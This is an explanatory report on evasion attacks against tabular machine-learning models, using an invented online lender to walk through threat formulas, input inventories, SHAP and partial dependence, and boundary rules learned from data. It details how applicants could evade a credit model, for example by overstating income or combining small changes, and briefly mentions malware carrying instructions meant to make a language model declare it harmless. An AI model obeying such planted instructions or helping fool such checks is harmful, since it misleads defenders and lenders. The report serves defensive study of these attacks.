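# Feature manipulation at inference time: boundary rules, input filtering and runtime detection

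## What it means to alter a model's inputs

A machine-learning model that sorts loan applications, photographs or network traffic works from a list of measured values. Each value, such as an income, the brightness of a pixel or a packet count, is called a feature. Developers fit the model to past cases during training. Inference time, also called runtime, is when the trained model answers requests. Feature manipulation means deliberately changing feature values at inference time to get a desired decision. Security writers call this evasion, and researchers call an input that has been changed to make the model err an adversarial example. This report uses the plainer term "altered input".

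People were altering models' inputs before today's neural networks existed. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, trace early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. It also happens outside laboratories. They report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

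The running example is an invented online lender. Its model scores 100,000 applications a month, and 200 of them contain deliberately altered values.

### From the form to the decision

Felipe Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, describes the path a request takes through such a system. Suppose a loan applicant earns 2,400 dollars a month, pays 960 a month on existing debts, and types both figures into the lender's form. The lender's services add data they hold or buy, such as a credit-bureau record. Software then computes the features, including the ratio of debt payments to income, which is 0.40. The model turns the features into a score, here an estimated 0.23 probability of default. Finally, the decision layer compares the score with a threshold of 0.20 and declines the loan.

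If the applicant enters an income of 3,200 instead of 2,400, the ratio falls to 0.30, the score falls to (say) 0.17, and the decision layer approves the application. The applicant changes the ratio only indirectly, because the lender computes it from the income.

An outsider can alter values at the start of this path: in the form, in uploaded documents, and in any behaviour that the lender records. That last group can be large. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, worked with data on about 300,000 home-loan applicants and assumed that an attacker could modify 28 of the 33 features, including the time of the loan appointment. Bureau records are harder to reach. To overwrite the computed ratio, the score or the threshold, an attacker needs access to the lender's own systems, and ordinary access control is the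 defence there. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, draw the same line when they confine their attacks on a Lending Club model to features an applicant can change. (Lending Club is a US lending company whose loan records many of these studies use.)

Researchers distinguish the problem space, which is the real form, file or web page, from the feature space, which is the list of numbers computed from it. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) stress in *CaFA* that an attack can succeed in feature space and still be impossible to carry out. For example, no form could produce an income of 3,200, payments of 960 and a payment-to-income ratio of 0.40, because the ratio computed from those amounts is 0.30.

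Almeida says a model is exposed when users control some of its features and somebody gains by changing them. Both conditions hold for a lender's model.

### The attack as a formula

Write $x$ for an application's feature values, $h(x)$ for its score and $t$ for the threshold, and let the lender decline whenever $h(x) \ge t$. An applicant facing refusal looks for a change $d$ such that

$$h(x+d) < t, \qquad d \in D(x).$$

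$D(x)$ is the allowed set, the changes this attacker could actually make. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, and Ben-Tov and colleagues both build it from conditions that come to roughly this:

$$D(x) = \{\, d : d_i = 0 \text{ for every fixed feature } i,\;\; x+d \in \Omega,\;\; c(x, x+d) \le B \,\}$$

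The attacker cannot change fixed features. $\Omega$ is the set of feature lists that a real application could produce. The function $c$ measures the size of the change or the resources it takes, and $B$ is the largest value of $c$ the attacker can manage. For the applicant above, $d = (+800,\ 0,\ -0.10)$, with the features in the order income, payments, ratio.

Robust accuracy, the usual measure of a model's safety, is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within stated limits, $D$. Most disagreements about a model's safety are disagreements about $D$. A robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted without $D$, and one measured for tiny changes doesn't show how the model handles an applicant who overstates their income by a third.

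The formula also doesn't distinguish true values from false ones. An applicant who pays off a credit card before applying changes the features too, and no lender wants to prevent that. Kireev and colleagues deliberately omit the common requirement that an altered input keep its true class. They count any change as a threat if it is feasible, affordable and gets the attacker the desired decision. The lender has to tell false values from real improvements some other way, usually by checking where a value came from.

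### Why image distances fit tables badly

Research on altered inputs developed around photographs, where the last condition in $D$ is normally a limit on the distance, $\lVert d \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) describes the common choices: $L_1$ adds up the sizes of all the changes, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one feature. A distance limit suits images because every feature is a pixel value on the same scale, and a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the altered picture looking the same to a person.

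A loan application mixes amounts, counts and categories on different scales, often with missing values. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) argues that the differing scales compromise all of these distances, and that counting the changed features (the $L_0$ measure) is preferable. Categories cause a further problem because software usually encodes a choice among three loan purposes as three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. Switching purpose, for example from [0,1,0] to [1,0,0], is then a large jump of the same size whatever the two purposes are, as *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out.

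If the lender rescales monthly incomes of 0 to 20,000 dollars to the range 0 to 1, an $L_2$ limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows an applicant to misstate income by up to 2,000 dollars but rules out any change of loan purpose. Allowing one change of purpose requires a limit of at least $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and the applicant could then instead move income from the bottom of its range to the top. So no value of $\varepsilon$ matches what a dishonest applicant would plausibly do.

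Kireev and colleagues go further and doubt that closeness is the right idea at all. In their example, a fraudster changes a transaction from 200 dollars to 201, or to 2,000, or sends it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. It is unclear which of these changes is imperceptible, or why a defender should care only about imperceptible ones. They replace distance with the attacker's cost, and they add the attacker's gain, because a fraudulent 2,000 dollars is worth more effort than 200. This looks right for the lender, since typing 3,200 costs no more than typing 2,500, while forging a payslip to back it up costs something. The defender must then estimate the attacker's costs, though Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound is enough.

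There is also a decent argument for keeping distance as a measure. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites work with a major bank in which human operators could stop attacks by manual checks, so an alteration had to look unremarkable. The paper keeps $L_2$, but acknowledges that nobody had compared the rival measures of imperceptibility with human judgement. The size of a change therefore matters alongside its cost for a lender whose underwriters read borderline files, but this argument does not apply where no person checks the inputs.

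Getting $\Omega$ wrong does more damage than picking the wrong distance. Simonetto and colleagues took 4,000 Lending Club requests from the class a model should reject and attacked a neural network with projected gradient descent, a standard image method that repeatedly changes an input slightly to raise the model's error. The attack changed the decision on 22.2% of the requests, but none of the altered requests was feasible. In real data, for instance, the monthly instalment has to agree with the loan amount, interest rate and term. A tester who stopped there would have reported a success rate of zero and called the model safe, but the attack was badly chosen. The same team then ran a search that treated feasibility as part of its goal. This search succeeded on 97.5% of the requests against the neural network and 41.5% against a random forest, a model built from many decision trees.

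### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can calculate which input changes move the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses but not how it weights them.

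Black-box attackers do better when the model returns a score, because a score shows whether the last change helped. The invented lender returns only "approved" or "declined", which gives them less information. Vassilev and colleagues estimate that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, whereas *Input threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, gives a figure in the thousands for an attacker with no knowledge of the model. In either case, the lender would easily notice one person filing that many loan applications.

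In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an altered input on a different model that does a similar job, then uses it on the target. OWASP counts this as zero queries to the target during the search, so limits on repeated applications don't prevent it. The attack is more likely to succeed when the two models are more alike. Lending Club's loan records are public, so a lender shouldn't assume that outsiders lack a comparable model.

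An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed to account for the defence, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Real attackers may not bother with mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues relay a case study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. These were made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, and showed no sign of optimisation. That fits Almeida's description of attackers who learn by trial and error. But the sample held only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack good enough for the detector to pass with confidence. White-box tests remain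 useful for assessing the worst case, but their success rates don't predict how much fraud will occur.

### Poisoned data, and a name with two meanings

Poisoning differs from altering an input because it takes place during training, when the attacker inserts or changes records from which the model will learn, and so changes the model. An altered input leaves the model unchanged and produces one wrong answer. False repayment histories planted in a lender's training records make the model worse for every later applicant, whereas a false income typed into an application affects only that loan. Backdoor attacks combine both methods by planting a pattern during training and presenting it at runtime. Altered inputs can also poison a model by accident, since lenders retrain on past applications, including any with undetected false incomes.

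The distinction matters because "feature manipulation" can refer to either side of it. Version 2.0 of the AI security framework from Databricks, a data-platform company, lists 62 risks across 12 components of an AI system. Feature manipulation is risk 2.2, under data preparation. It is the risk that an attacker introduces bias during feature engineering, the work of turning raw data into features before training. The corresponding controls include restricting who can log in and tracking changes to the stored features. A note after the risk table places evasion attacks and other adversarial examples out of scope. An extension published by Databricks (2026) adds 35 risks concerning AI agents, for a total of 97.

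Almeida, by contrast, writes of users who manipulate feature values to influence a live model, and from here on the term has only that meaning. A lender that put every control for risk 2.2 in place would protect its feature pipeline from intruders and its own staff, but it would still give the loan to the applicant who types 3,200.

### Rules, filters and detectors

A boundary rule is a condition that an input must meet before the model scores it. It can concern type (income is a number), range (income is not negative and is below a ceiling), a relation between features (the ratio equals payments divided by income) or source (income comes from a payroll record, not from the form). A legitimate application that meets the conditions reaches the model unchanged, but one that fails them is stopped even if every value in it is true. This may happen to a surgeon whose income exceeds the ceiling.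 Almeida suggests a softer version that changes an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, which would give the surgeon a score based on an income lower than the real one. The false 3,200 passes any sensible check on type, range and relation, so only a condition on its source would stop it.

An input filter rewrites inputs before they reach the model, to remove alterations. It may smooth images, compress them or add noise, and the lender's filter might round incomes to the nearest 500 dollars. Rounding removes a finely tuned increase of 40 dollars, because 2,400 and 2,440 both become 2,500. It has little effect on the large lie, since 3,200 becomes 3,000. It also changes honest applications, so incomes of 2,740 and 2,760 end up 500 dollars apart. OWASP warns that distorting every input can make the model less accurate. It describes a way to avoid this by scoring both the original and the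 distorted version and treating a strong disagreement as a sign of attack, which makes the filter part of a detector.

A runtime detector checks whether an input, or a series of inputs, is an attack and raises an alarm if so, without changing the values. The effect of an alarm on an honest applicant depends on the response, which might be a log entry, a delay, a manual review or a refusal. The key figure is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that a detector (or a rule) wrongly flags. At 1%, the lender would flag 998 of its 99,800 honest applications each month, about five for every altered application. OWASP also cautions that looking for unusual inputs often fails against evasion, because attackers make altered inputs resemble normal ones. Many honest applicants earn 3,200, but it is unusual for one person to submit three applications in one evening with incomes of 2,400,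 2,800 and 3,200, even though each would pass on its own.

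## Listing the inputs an attacker can change

Before writing a rule or testing a filter, a defender has to decide what belongs in the allowed set $D$, the changes an attacker could actually make. The practical way to do that is an inventory, with one row per feature and four things recorded in each row:

- who supplies the value
- whether an independent source confirms it
- what it costs someone to change it
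- how far a change moves the score, and in which direction

Usually no one person knows every input an attacker can change. Almeida notes that whether users control a feature depends entirely on how the system was built, so data scientists may have to ask engineers which information feeds the feature at inference time. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same gap between security engineers and data scientists at Microsoft, and offers review questions both can discuss. One is whether the team has defined a well-formed input for its model, and what it does with inputs that don't fit.

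The supplier is whoever first produced the value, not the last system that passed it on. An income figure in the lender's customer database may be one the customer typed two years ago. Similarly, a matching figure in another company's file doesn't confirm the income if the same applicant typed it there too.

An attacker who changes an input may have to spend money and time, risk getting caught, and give up something else of value. The inventory should show where these drawbacks are small and the gain is large.

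### Measuring the effect on the score

Almeida recommends two tools for the last entry in each row. SHAP, a method borrowed from game theory, divides one applicant's score among the features. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the average score when the features in $S$ keep this applicant's values and the others vary as they do in past data. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

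The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, with the applicant's features revealed one at a time and the average taken over every possible order. An applicant's SHAP values add up to the difference between their score and the average score. Almeida favours the beeswarm plot, which draws one dot per person for each feature. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature was high or low. If the dots for high incomes all sit on the side that lowers the default score, the lender knows that a dishonest applicant will overstate their income.

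A partial dependence plot shows which particular values matter. It sets feature $j$ to a value $u$ for all $n$ people in a dataset, leaves their other features alone, and averages the scores:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h\big(u,\, x^{(k)}_{-j}\big).$$

Almeida's example is a model in which predicted heart-disease risk climbs steeply from about age 54. If an insurer paid benefits to high-risk customers and let them report their own age, people would learn to claim to be older than that.

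Both tools can mislead when features interact. Take a toy model that uses only loan size and term, with a quarter of past applicants in each cell:

| | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Large loan | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Switching from a 36-month term to a 60-month term lowers the score of an applicant for a large loan from 0.23 to 0.17, below the lender's threshold of 0.20. But the average score is 0.20 at either length, so the partial dependence plot for term is flat, and a lender relying on it would conclude that term doesn't matter.

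SHAP does a little better here. It splits the interaction equally, giving this applicant +0.015 each for size and term. The beeswarm plot would therefore show that term has some influence, but the 36-month dots would fall on both sides of zero, with no clear direction. Anyone who read the +0.015 as the most the applicant could gain by changing the term would expect a score of 0.215 and a refusal, but the change actually lowers the score by 0.06, four times as much.

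Features computed from one another cause a second problem. Suppose that in the lender's full model, raising income from 2,400 to 3,200 dollars lowers the score by 0.02 if the payment-to-income ratio stays at 0.40. A partial dependence plot would show roughly this drop, since it changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. On a real form, the higher income also lowers the ratio to 0.30, and the score drops by 0.06.

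Almeida suggests counterfactual explanations for interactions. A counterfactual is a changed version of one case that gets a different decision. The lender can produce them directly by taking last month's declined applications, changing a value on the form, and letting the software recompute every feature. It can then count how many decisions flip, which measures what an applicant could gain. It should repeat this with pairs of changes, which takes little compute because eight features make only 28 pairs. The plots are still useful for choosing which values to try.

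### Changing the object behind the numbers

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what an attack in the problem space, on the real program or document, has to achieve. Write $z$ for the object, $g(z)$ for the features that software computes from it, and $T$ for a real change such as adding code. The attacker wants to move the features by $d$ but gets

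$$g(T(z)) = x + d + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ holds the side effects. A program that calls a new function also needs valid parameters for the call and the libraries behind it, and those show up as features of their own. They follow no plan of the attacker's, so they can push the score either way.

The real change also has to meet four conditions:

- It must be available to the attacker, who may be able to add things but not remove them.
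- It must preserve what the object is for, so malware still has to work as malware.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive ordinary preprocessing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature list exists within the constraints $\Omega$. An attack on the feature list guarantees a real one if the attacker can make every permitted change to the features without side effects, which is roughly true of pixels and rarely true of software. If a thorough search of the feature space finds nothing, that is evidence that no real attack exists, as long as $\Omega$ allows everything a real object could do. Any attack the search does find still has to be tried on the real form or file.

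Researchers tested the attack using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. It targeted DREBIN, a detector that records whether an app has components such as particular permissions and web addresses, then adds up a weight for each. The attack only added code, in pieces taken from harmless apps, and the researchers discarded any piece whose side effects made an app look more malicious overall. They started with malware that the detector had caught, which was 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for a hardened version of it. Every altered app they managed to produce evaded both detectors, typically after a few minutes of computing.

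The 100% figure excludes apps on which the code-copying software crashed, and the attacker knew the detector completely. The comparison between the two detectors is still useful. The hardened version spreads its weights evenly to force an attacker to change more features. The attacker did have to change more, but this did not change the outcome, because one piece of copied code adds many features. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring an attacker's effort by how much the features change overestimates the defence.

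An inventory should therefore list actions as well as features, and record every feature each action changes. Suppose an applicant wants a lower monthly instalment on a loan of 6,000 dollars at 12% a year. The instalment is not on the form, but extending the term from 36 to 60 months cuts it from 199 dollars to 133. That action changes both the term and the instalment, and also the interest rate if the lender charges more for longer loans.

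It also helps to note whether an attacker can both raise and lower a value. The Android attack only added components, so it would fail against a model in which added components could never lower the suspicion score. Marshall and colleagues recommend such one-directional (monotonic) models for this reason, but that choice has to be made before training.

### Why a short list is not a safe one

An inventory may end with only a handful of features that an attacker can change. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) tested whether such restrictions protect a model in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*. They trained neural networks to separate normal network traffic from several kinds of attack, using two public datasets. NSL-KDD has 41 features and 125,973 training records, and UNSW-NB15 has 48 features and 175,341 training records. The models were right about 77% of the time on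 NSL-KDD and 75% on UNSW-NB15.

Their attack had to respect relations found in the data. For example, a service that runs only over TCP could not appear in a UDP connection. It still made the models label malicious traffic as benign more than 95% of the time, about as often as comparable attacks succeeded on two image datasets. In one run on NSL-KDD, it needed to change only about four values per record.

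The researchers then removed the attacker's control over randomly chosen features. They trained a new model on NSL-KDD alone and chose 317 malicious records that it classified most clearly. They tried 55,723 different sets of locked features, for 17,664,191 attempts in all. The success rate began to fall only when the attacker controlled about 12 of the 41 features. With five random features, it was still slightly under 50%.

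The number of features an attacker controls is therefore a poor measure of safety. Part of the reason is that almost all the NSL-KDD records that used the IRC chat service were benign, as were those with a high count of accesses to certain files, so the attack kept setting those two values. One feature that nearly decides the answer by itself helps an attacker more than ten that barely affect it. The figure of just under 50% is an average over random sets, so a defender can't use it to judge how dangerous a particular set of five is.

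Sheatsley and colleagues altered records, not traffic. They did not send the altered connections over a network to see whether the attacks still worked, a check they acknowledge would be hard. Their method allows switching a connection from UDP to TCP, which could easily ruin a real attack. In the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues, the study establishes the necessary condition for a real attack but does not show that the attack would work.

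*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues the other side for network detectors, saying that correlated and constrained features make such attacks even less feasible and that real attackers can't see the model's internals anyway. The point about access is fair, but the one about constraints looks weaker, because Sheatsley and colleagues enforced constraints and still succeeded, and the Android study produced working programs that met much stricter ones. I would not count a constraint as protection until someone has tried to get round it with real objects.

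### What attackers have been seen to do

The best-documented case comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. An entry dated December 2022 adds detail on the 100 phishing pages mentioned earlier, which Norton's research group reported. The detector combined several image classifiers, each looking for a different sign of phishing, and the attackers had mostly altered brand logos. ATLAS counts each method:

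| Change to the page | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured login | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined methods. The altered logos got past the model that compares a page with known brands, but according to ATLAS, other components of the system flagged the pages. The attackers had changed features that were easy to change, but a phishing page still needs a place to type a password, which is much harder for them to do without.

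The case appears in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a position paper by researchers and practitioners built around three industry case studies. An attacker can use a gradient to find which small input changes move a score fastest. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the collaboration could not identify any attacker who computed gradients to mount a real attack.

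Attackers can still search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone without gradients could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The organiser's results, in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, suggest how much the effort varies. Four teams reached the maximum of 70 points, using between 320 and 9,982 queries, while another team made 110,222 queries and scored 3. A defender who fills in the cost column with a typical number of attempts should expect skilled attackers to need far fewer.

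Later incidents mostly affect the confirmation and cost columns. ATLAS records that in October 2024 the security team Cato CTRL found criminals selling ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and matching selfie videos to defeat the checks for opening financial accounts. Forging a face on video was once expensive, but the old entry in the cost column is wrong once a ready-made tool is on sale. An inventory therefore needs a date and a review schedule.

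The email-security company IRONSCALES describes a fake billing notice sent to a US school district. The sender had added 58 invisible characters to the subject line and 76 to the display name so that software would not find the brand name intact. The message also passed three standard sender checks because it came from a genuine 24-year-old domain that had been hijacked. The company says its product caught the message from the link's reputation and the sender's unusual behaviour, though this is a vendor's account of its own success. The hijacked domain shows that an attacker can control even an independent source that confirms a value.

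The ATLAS entries from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern language models and agents, where the altered input is text. In June 2025, for instance, Check Point Research reported a malware prototype containing instructions meant to make a language model declare it harmless. The instructions failed on the models the company tested. None of these cases involves a credit model. They support the general expectation that people will make easy, crude changes first, but they include no rate that the lender could apply to its own 100,000 applications.

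### The lender's list

The table below shows eight of the lender's features for the applicant from the running example. This person earns 2,400 dollars a month, pays 960 on existing debts, wants to borrow 6,000 dollars over 36 months and scores 0.23. The last column gives the new score after the software recomputes everything that depends on the change. All the scores are invented.

| Feature | Who supplies it | Independent check | Cost of a change | New score |
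|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Applicant | None, unless staff ask for a payslip | Nothing, or a forged payslip | 0.17 if 3,200 |
| Payroll-verified income | Payroll company, with the applicant's consent | The employer's own records | High to falsify, nothing to withhold | 0.22 if the record shows 2,400 |
| Loan amount | Applicant | The loan contract | A smaller loan | 0.22 if 5,000 |
| Term | Applicant | The loan contract | About 830 dollars more interest | 0.21 if 60 months |
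| Monthly instalment | Lender's software | Recalculation | Same as for amount or term | Counted under amount and term |
| Debt payments divided by income | Lender's software, from the form | Credit bureau, for some debts | Nothing to understate debts | 0.19 if payments are given as 720 |
| Open accounts | Credit bureau | Reports from other lenders | Weeks, and a real account closed | 0.22 if one fewer |
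| Total accounts | Credit bureau | Reports from other lenders | Weeks, and a real account opened | 0.24 if one more |

The cheap lies are in the income and debt rows. Either one gets this applicant approved, and neither costs anything unless somebody checks.

Applicants can change the loan amount and term just as easily, but this is less of a threat to the lender because the contract makes the entered values true. An applicant who picks 60 months to get approved really does have 60 months to repay. If that person is still a bad risk, the model underestimates the risk of long loans, and verifying the applicant's entries won't correct that.

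An attacker also can't set the number of open accounts and the total number of accounts to arbitrary values. Opening an account raises both counts, while closing one lowers only the open count. Defenders can use relations like these to write boundary rules.

Reading the table one row at a time understates the risk, because an applicant can combine changes. An applicant who overstates income by only 300 dollars, to 2,700, scores about 0.205, and the lender declines. Choosing a 60-month term with the true income gives 0.21, and the lender declines again. Making both changes gives about 0.185, if the two effects add up, and the lender approves the loan. The applicant fills in four numbers (income, debts, amount and term), which affect five of the eight features.

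The payroll-verified income figure is the safest input in the inventory, but an applicant can withhold it. Suppose the lender uses the payroll figure instead of the stated one whenever it has it. An applicant whose record shows 2,400 then gains nothing by typing 3,200. However, the lookup needs consent. If the applicant refuses, the payroll field stays blank, the lender falls back on the typed figure, and the score drops to 0.17. The lender could remove stated income from the model, but that would make the model somewhat less accurate for people with no payroll record. If the lender keeps stated income, the inventory needs a separate row for the blank payroll field, with a cost of zero.

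## Setting and enforcing rules on feature values

An inventory lists the values an applicant could change. Boundary rules check those values before the model uses them, and most take a line or two of code. The hard part is finding conditions that honest applications meet and altered ones don't.

### Four kinds of rule

Researchers who attack models in order to test them need the same rules as defenders, because an attack that produces impossible records is weak evidence of a real risk. Simonetto and colleagues distinguished four kinds of rule. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a 2024 paper led by the same researcher, expresses all four in a small grammar. Its building blocks are constants, the features' values in the altered input, and their values in the original input. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division combine these into longer expressions. A simple rule either compares two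 expressions, with a sign such as $\le$ or $=$, or requires a feature to take one of a listed set of values. The words "and" and "or" join simple rules into longer ones. The lender could write one rule of each kind like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Value that cannot change | open accounts = original number of open accounts |
| Bounds | 0 ≤ monthly income ≤ 20,000 |
| Type | term ∈ {36, 60} |
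| Relation | open accounts ≤ total accounts |

If-then rules can also be written as "or" conditions. In the paper's data on phishing addresses, the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash becomes "no http, or at least one slash".

For its Lending Club credit data, the paper treats 19 features as unchangeable because the company supplies them, and adds ten relations. The bounds are the smallest and largest values in the training data. This is convenient, but one data-entry error can distort a bound. If one past applicant entered an annual income of $150,000 in the lender's monthly income field, the upper bound on monthly income becomes $150,000.

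People usually write such rules by hand. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 14 studies that wrote them from domain knowledge, and warns that incomplete rules let invalid records through. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also uses the grammar, to attack large pre-trained models for tabular data.

The rule in the first row of the table is harder for a lender to enforce than for a tester. A tester starts from a real record and knows the original value, but a lender sees only the value it receives. The lender therefore can't check whether the number of open accounts has been changed, and can only control where that number comes from.

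### Rules on source

That calls for a fifth kind of rule, on who may supply a value. The lender's server fetches the number of open accounts from the credit bureau and ignores any figure in the request. It computes the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. For values that users normally supply, Almeida suggests using an older figure from a trusted source instead. That figure may be out of date, as when a payroll record from three months ago doesn't include last month's pay rise.

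How much this helps depends on the model. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks on public financial datasets, with and without a rule that stopped the attack from changing fields the institution controls. On a dataset of online payments, the rule cut the number of decisions the attack changed with valid records from 93.7 to 4.3, averaged over three runs.

On Lending Club data, the bar didn't help at all. The attack flipped about 2,830 decisions with or without it. Of the altered records, 2,071 were valid without the bar, and all were valid with it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast with the payment data to which fields each model relies on. In the payment data, most of the useful information was in fields the attacker could no longer change. The credit model relied on fields like income, loan amount, purpose and term, which a borrower still controls.

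Some newer models also need source rules for data outside the application. A tabular foundation model takes a set of labelled example rows as input along with each new case, and those rows affect its answer. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) advises treating these rows as security-sensitive data and being careful about where they come from.

### Learning rules from data

To write the rule, someone has to know that an instalment follows from the amount, rate and term. Where nobody has written such relations down, software can look for them in past records. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses a method by Leslie Valiant that starts by assuming every possible rule holds, then deletes each rule that a real record breaks.

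Their smallest example has two true-or-false features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and four possible rules:

- $x_1$ or $x_2$
- $x_1$ or not $x_2$
- not $x_1$ or $x_2$
- not $x_1$ or not $x_2$

The data contains two records. The one with both features false breaks the first rule, and the one with both true breaks the last. Together, the two remaining rules require $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be equal.

For the lender, $x_1$ might mean that an applicant has an employer and $x_2$ that a payroll record exists. Someone who started a job last week has an employer but no payroll record yet. The learned rules reject that person, although nothing in the application is false. Each rule forbids exactly one combination, and the algorithm keeps every rule whose combination is absent from its two records, so the rules accept only the combinations in those records.

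When features have more values, the designer can choose $k$, the largest number of values that a rule may accept for each feature. A second example in the paper pairs a network protocol (TCP or UDP) with a service (SSH, DNS or NTP). The legitimate pairs are TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP. With $k = 2$, the algorithm can keep rules such as "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", and it correctly learns that SSH never goes with UDP. With $k = 1$, a rule can name only one service, as in "TCP or DNS". There are six such rules, and each fails on at least one of the four legitimate pairs, so the algorithm learns no rules.

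At the other extreme, suppose every feature has $n$ possible values and a rule may accept $n-1$ of them. Only one exact record can violate a rule that accepts all but one value of every feature, so the rule is kept unless that record appears in the training data. Together, the kept rules accept the training records and nothing else. Sheatsley and colleagues prove this and compare it to overfitting, where a model fits its training cases too closely to handle new ones.

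The experiments used $k = 1$, which leaves an attacker the most room. Even so, 1.7% of the genuine test records in the network data and 0.45% in the phishing data broke the learned rules. At these rates, the lender's rules would flag about 450 to 1,700 honest applications a month, compared with 200 altered ones. The rates would also change over time. If the lender introduced a 48-month loan, every application for it would break a rule learned from 36-month and 60-month loans. A sudden rise in violations is a useful sign that the rules are out of date.

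Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on a bank's marketing data. They deliberately corrupted genuine records, guided by four hand-written rules, and counted how many corrupted records each learned set of rules caught. Besides Valiant's rules, they tested denial constraints, which list facts that can't all hold for a pair of records. For instance, two loans with the same amount, rate and term can't have different instalments.

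| Learned rules | Number | Genuine records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

The medium set scored best on a measure that combines the two columns, but at the lender it would reject roughly 11,700 honest applications a month. It is therefore reasonable for testing a model but unusable for deciding which customers to reject.

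A newer approach produces rules that people can read. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) have a language model propose equations, inequalities and rules about categories from column descriptions and 100 sample rows. Ordinary code then tests each proposal on the whole table, keeps those that at most 0.5% of the relevant rows break, and sends the model counterexamples for the rest. For rules about categories, precision (the share of flagged records that really broke a rule) rose from 0.442 with a single prompt to 0.974 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.963 with Claude Sonnet 5.

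Zhao and colleagues built this to clean up synthetic data, not to stop attackers, and they point out that a rule can fit a table without being true. If every past applicant borrowed less than a year's income, the rule "loan below annual income" fits the table, but it may only describe past customers. An underwriter can read that rule and remove it, whereas 51,000 clauses are too many for anyone to check this way.

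Attackers can learn rules as well, so a defender shouldn't count on the rules staying secret. Ben-Tov and colleagues assume an attacker who mines sample data for constraints, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) includes a procedure for doing this in fields including loan processing.

### When a value breaks a rule

Take another application to the same lender, for 12,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months. For a loan of $P$ at monthly rate $r$ over $m$ months, the instalment is

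$$\frac{P\,r(1+r)^m}{(1+r)^m-1} = \frac{12{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1.01^{36}}{1.01^{36}-1} \approx 398.57.$$

The request that reaches the server gives an instalment of 300. That breaks the relation, and the lender can respond in several ways.

It could **reject** the request, which is safe and suits values that can't be right, such as a term of minus 36 months. But a fault in the lender's own app might have produced the 300, and rejection would then lock out every customer who uses that version.

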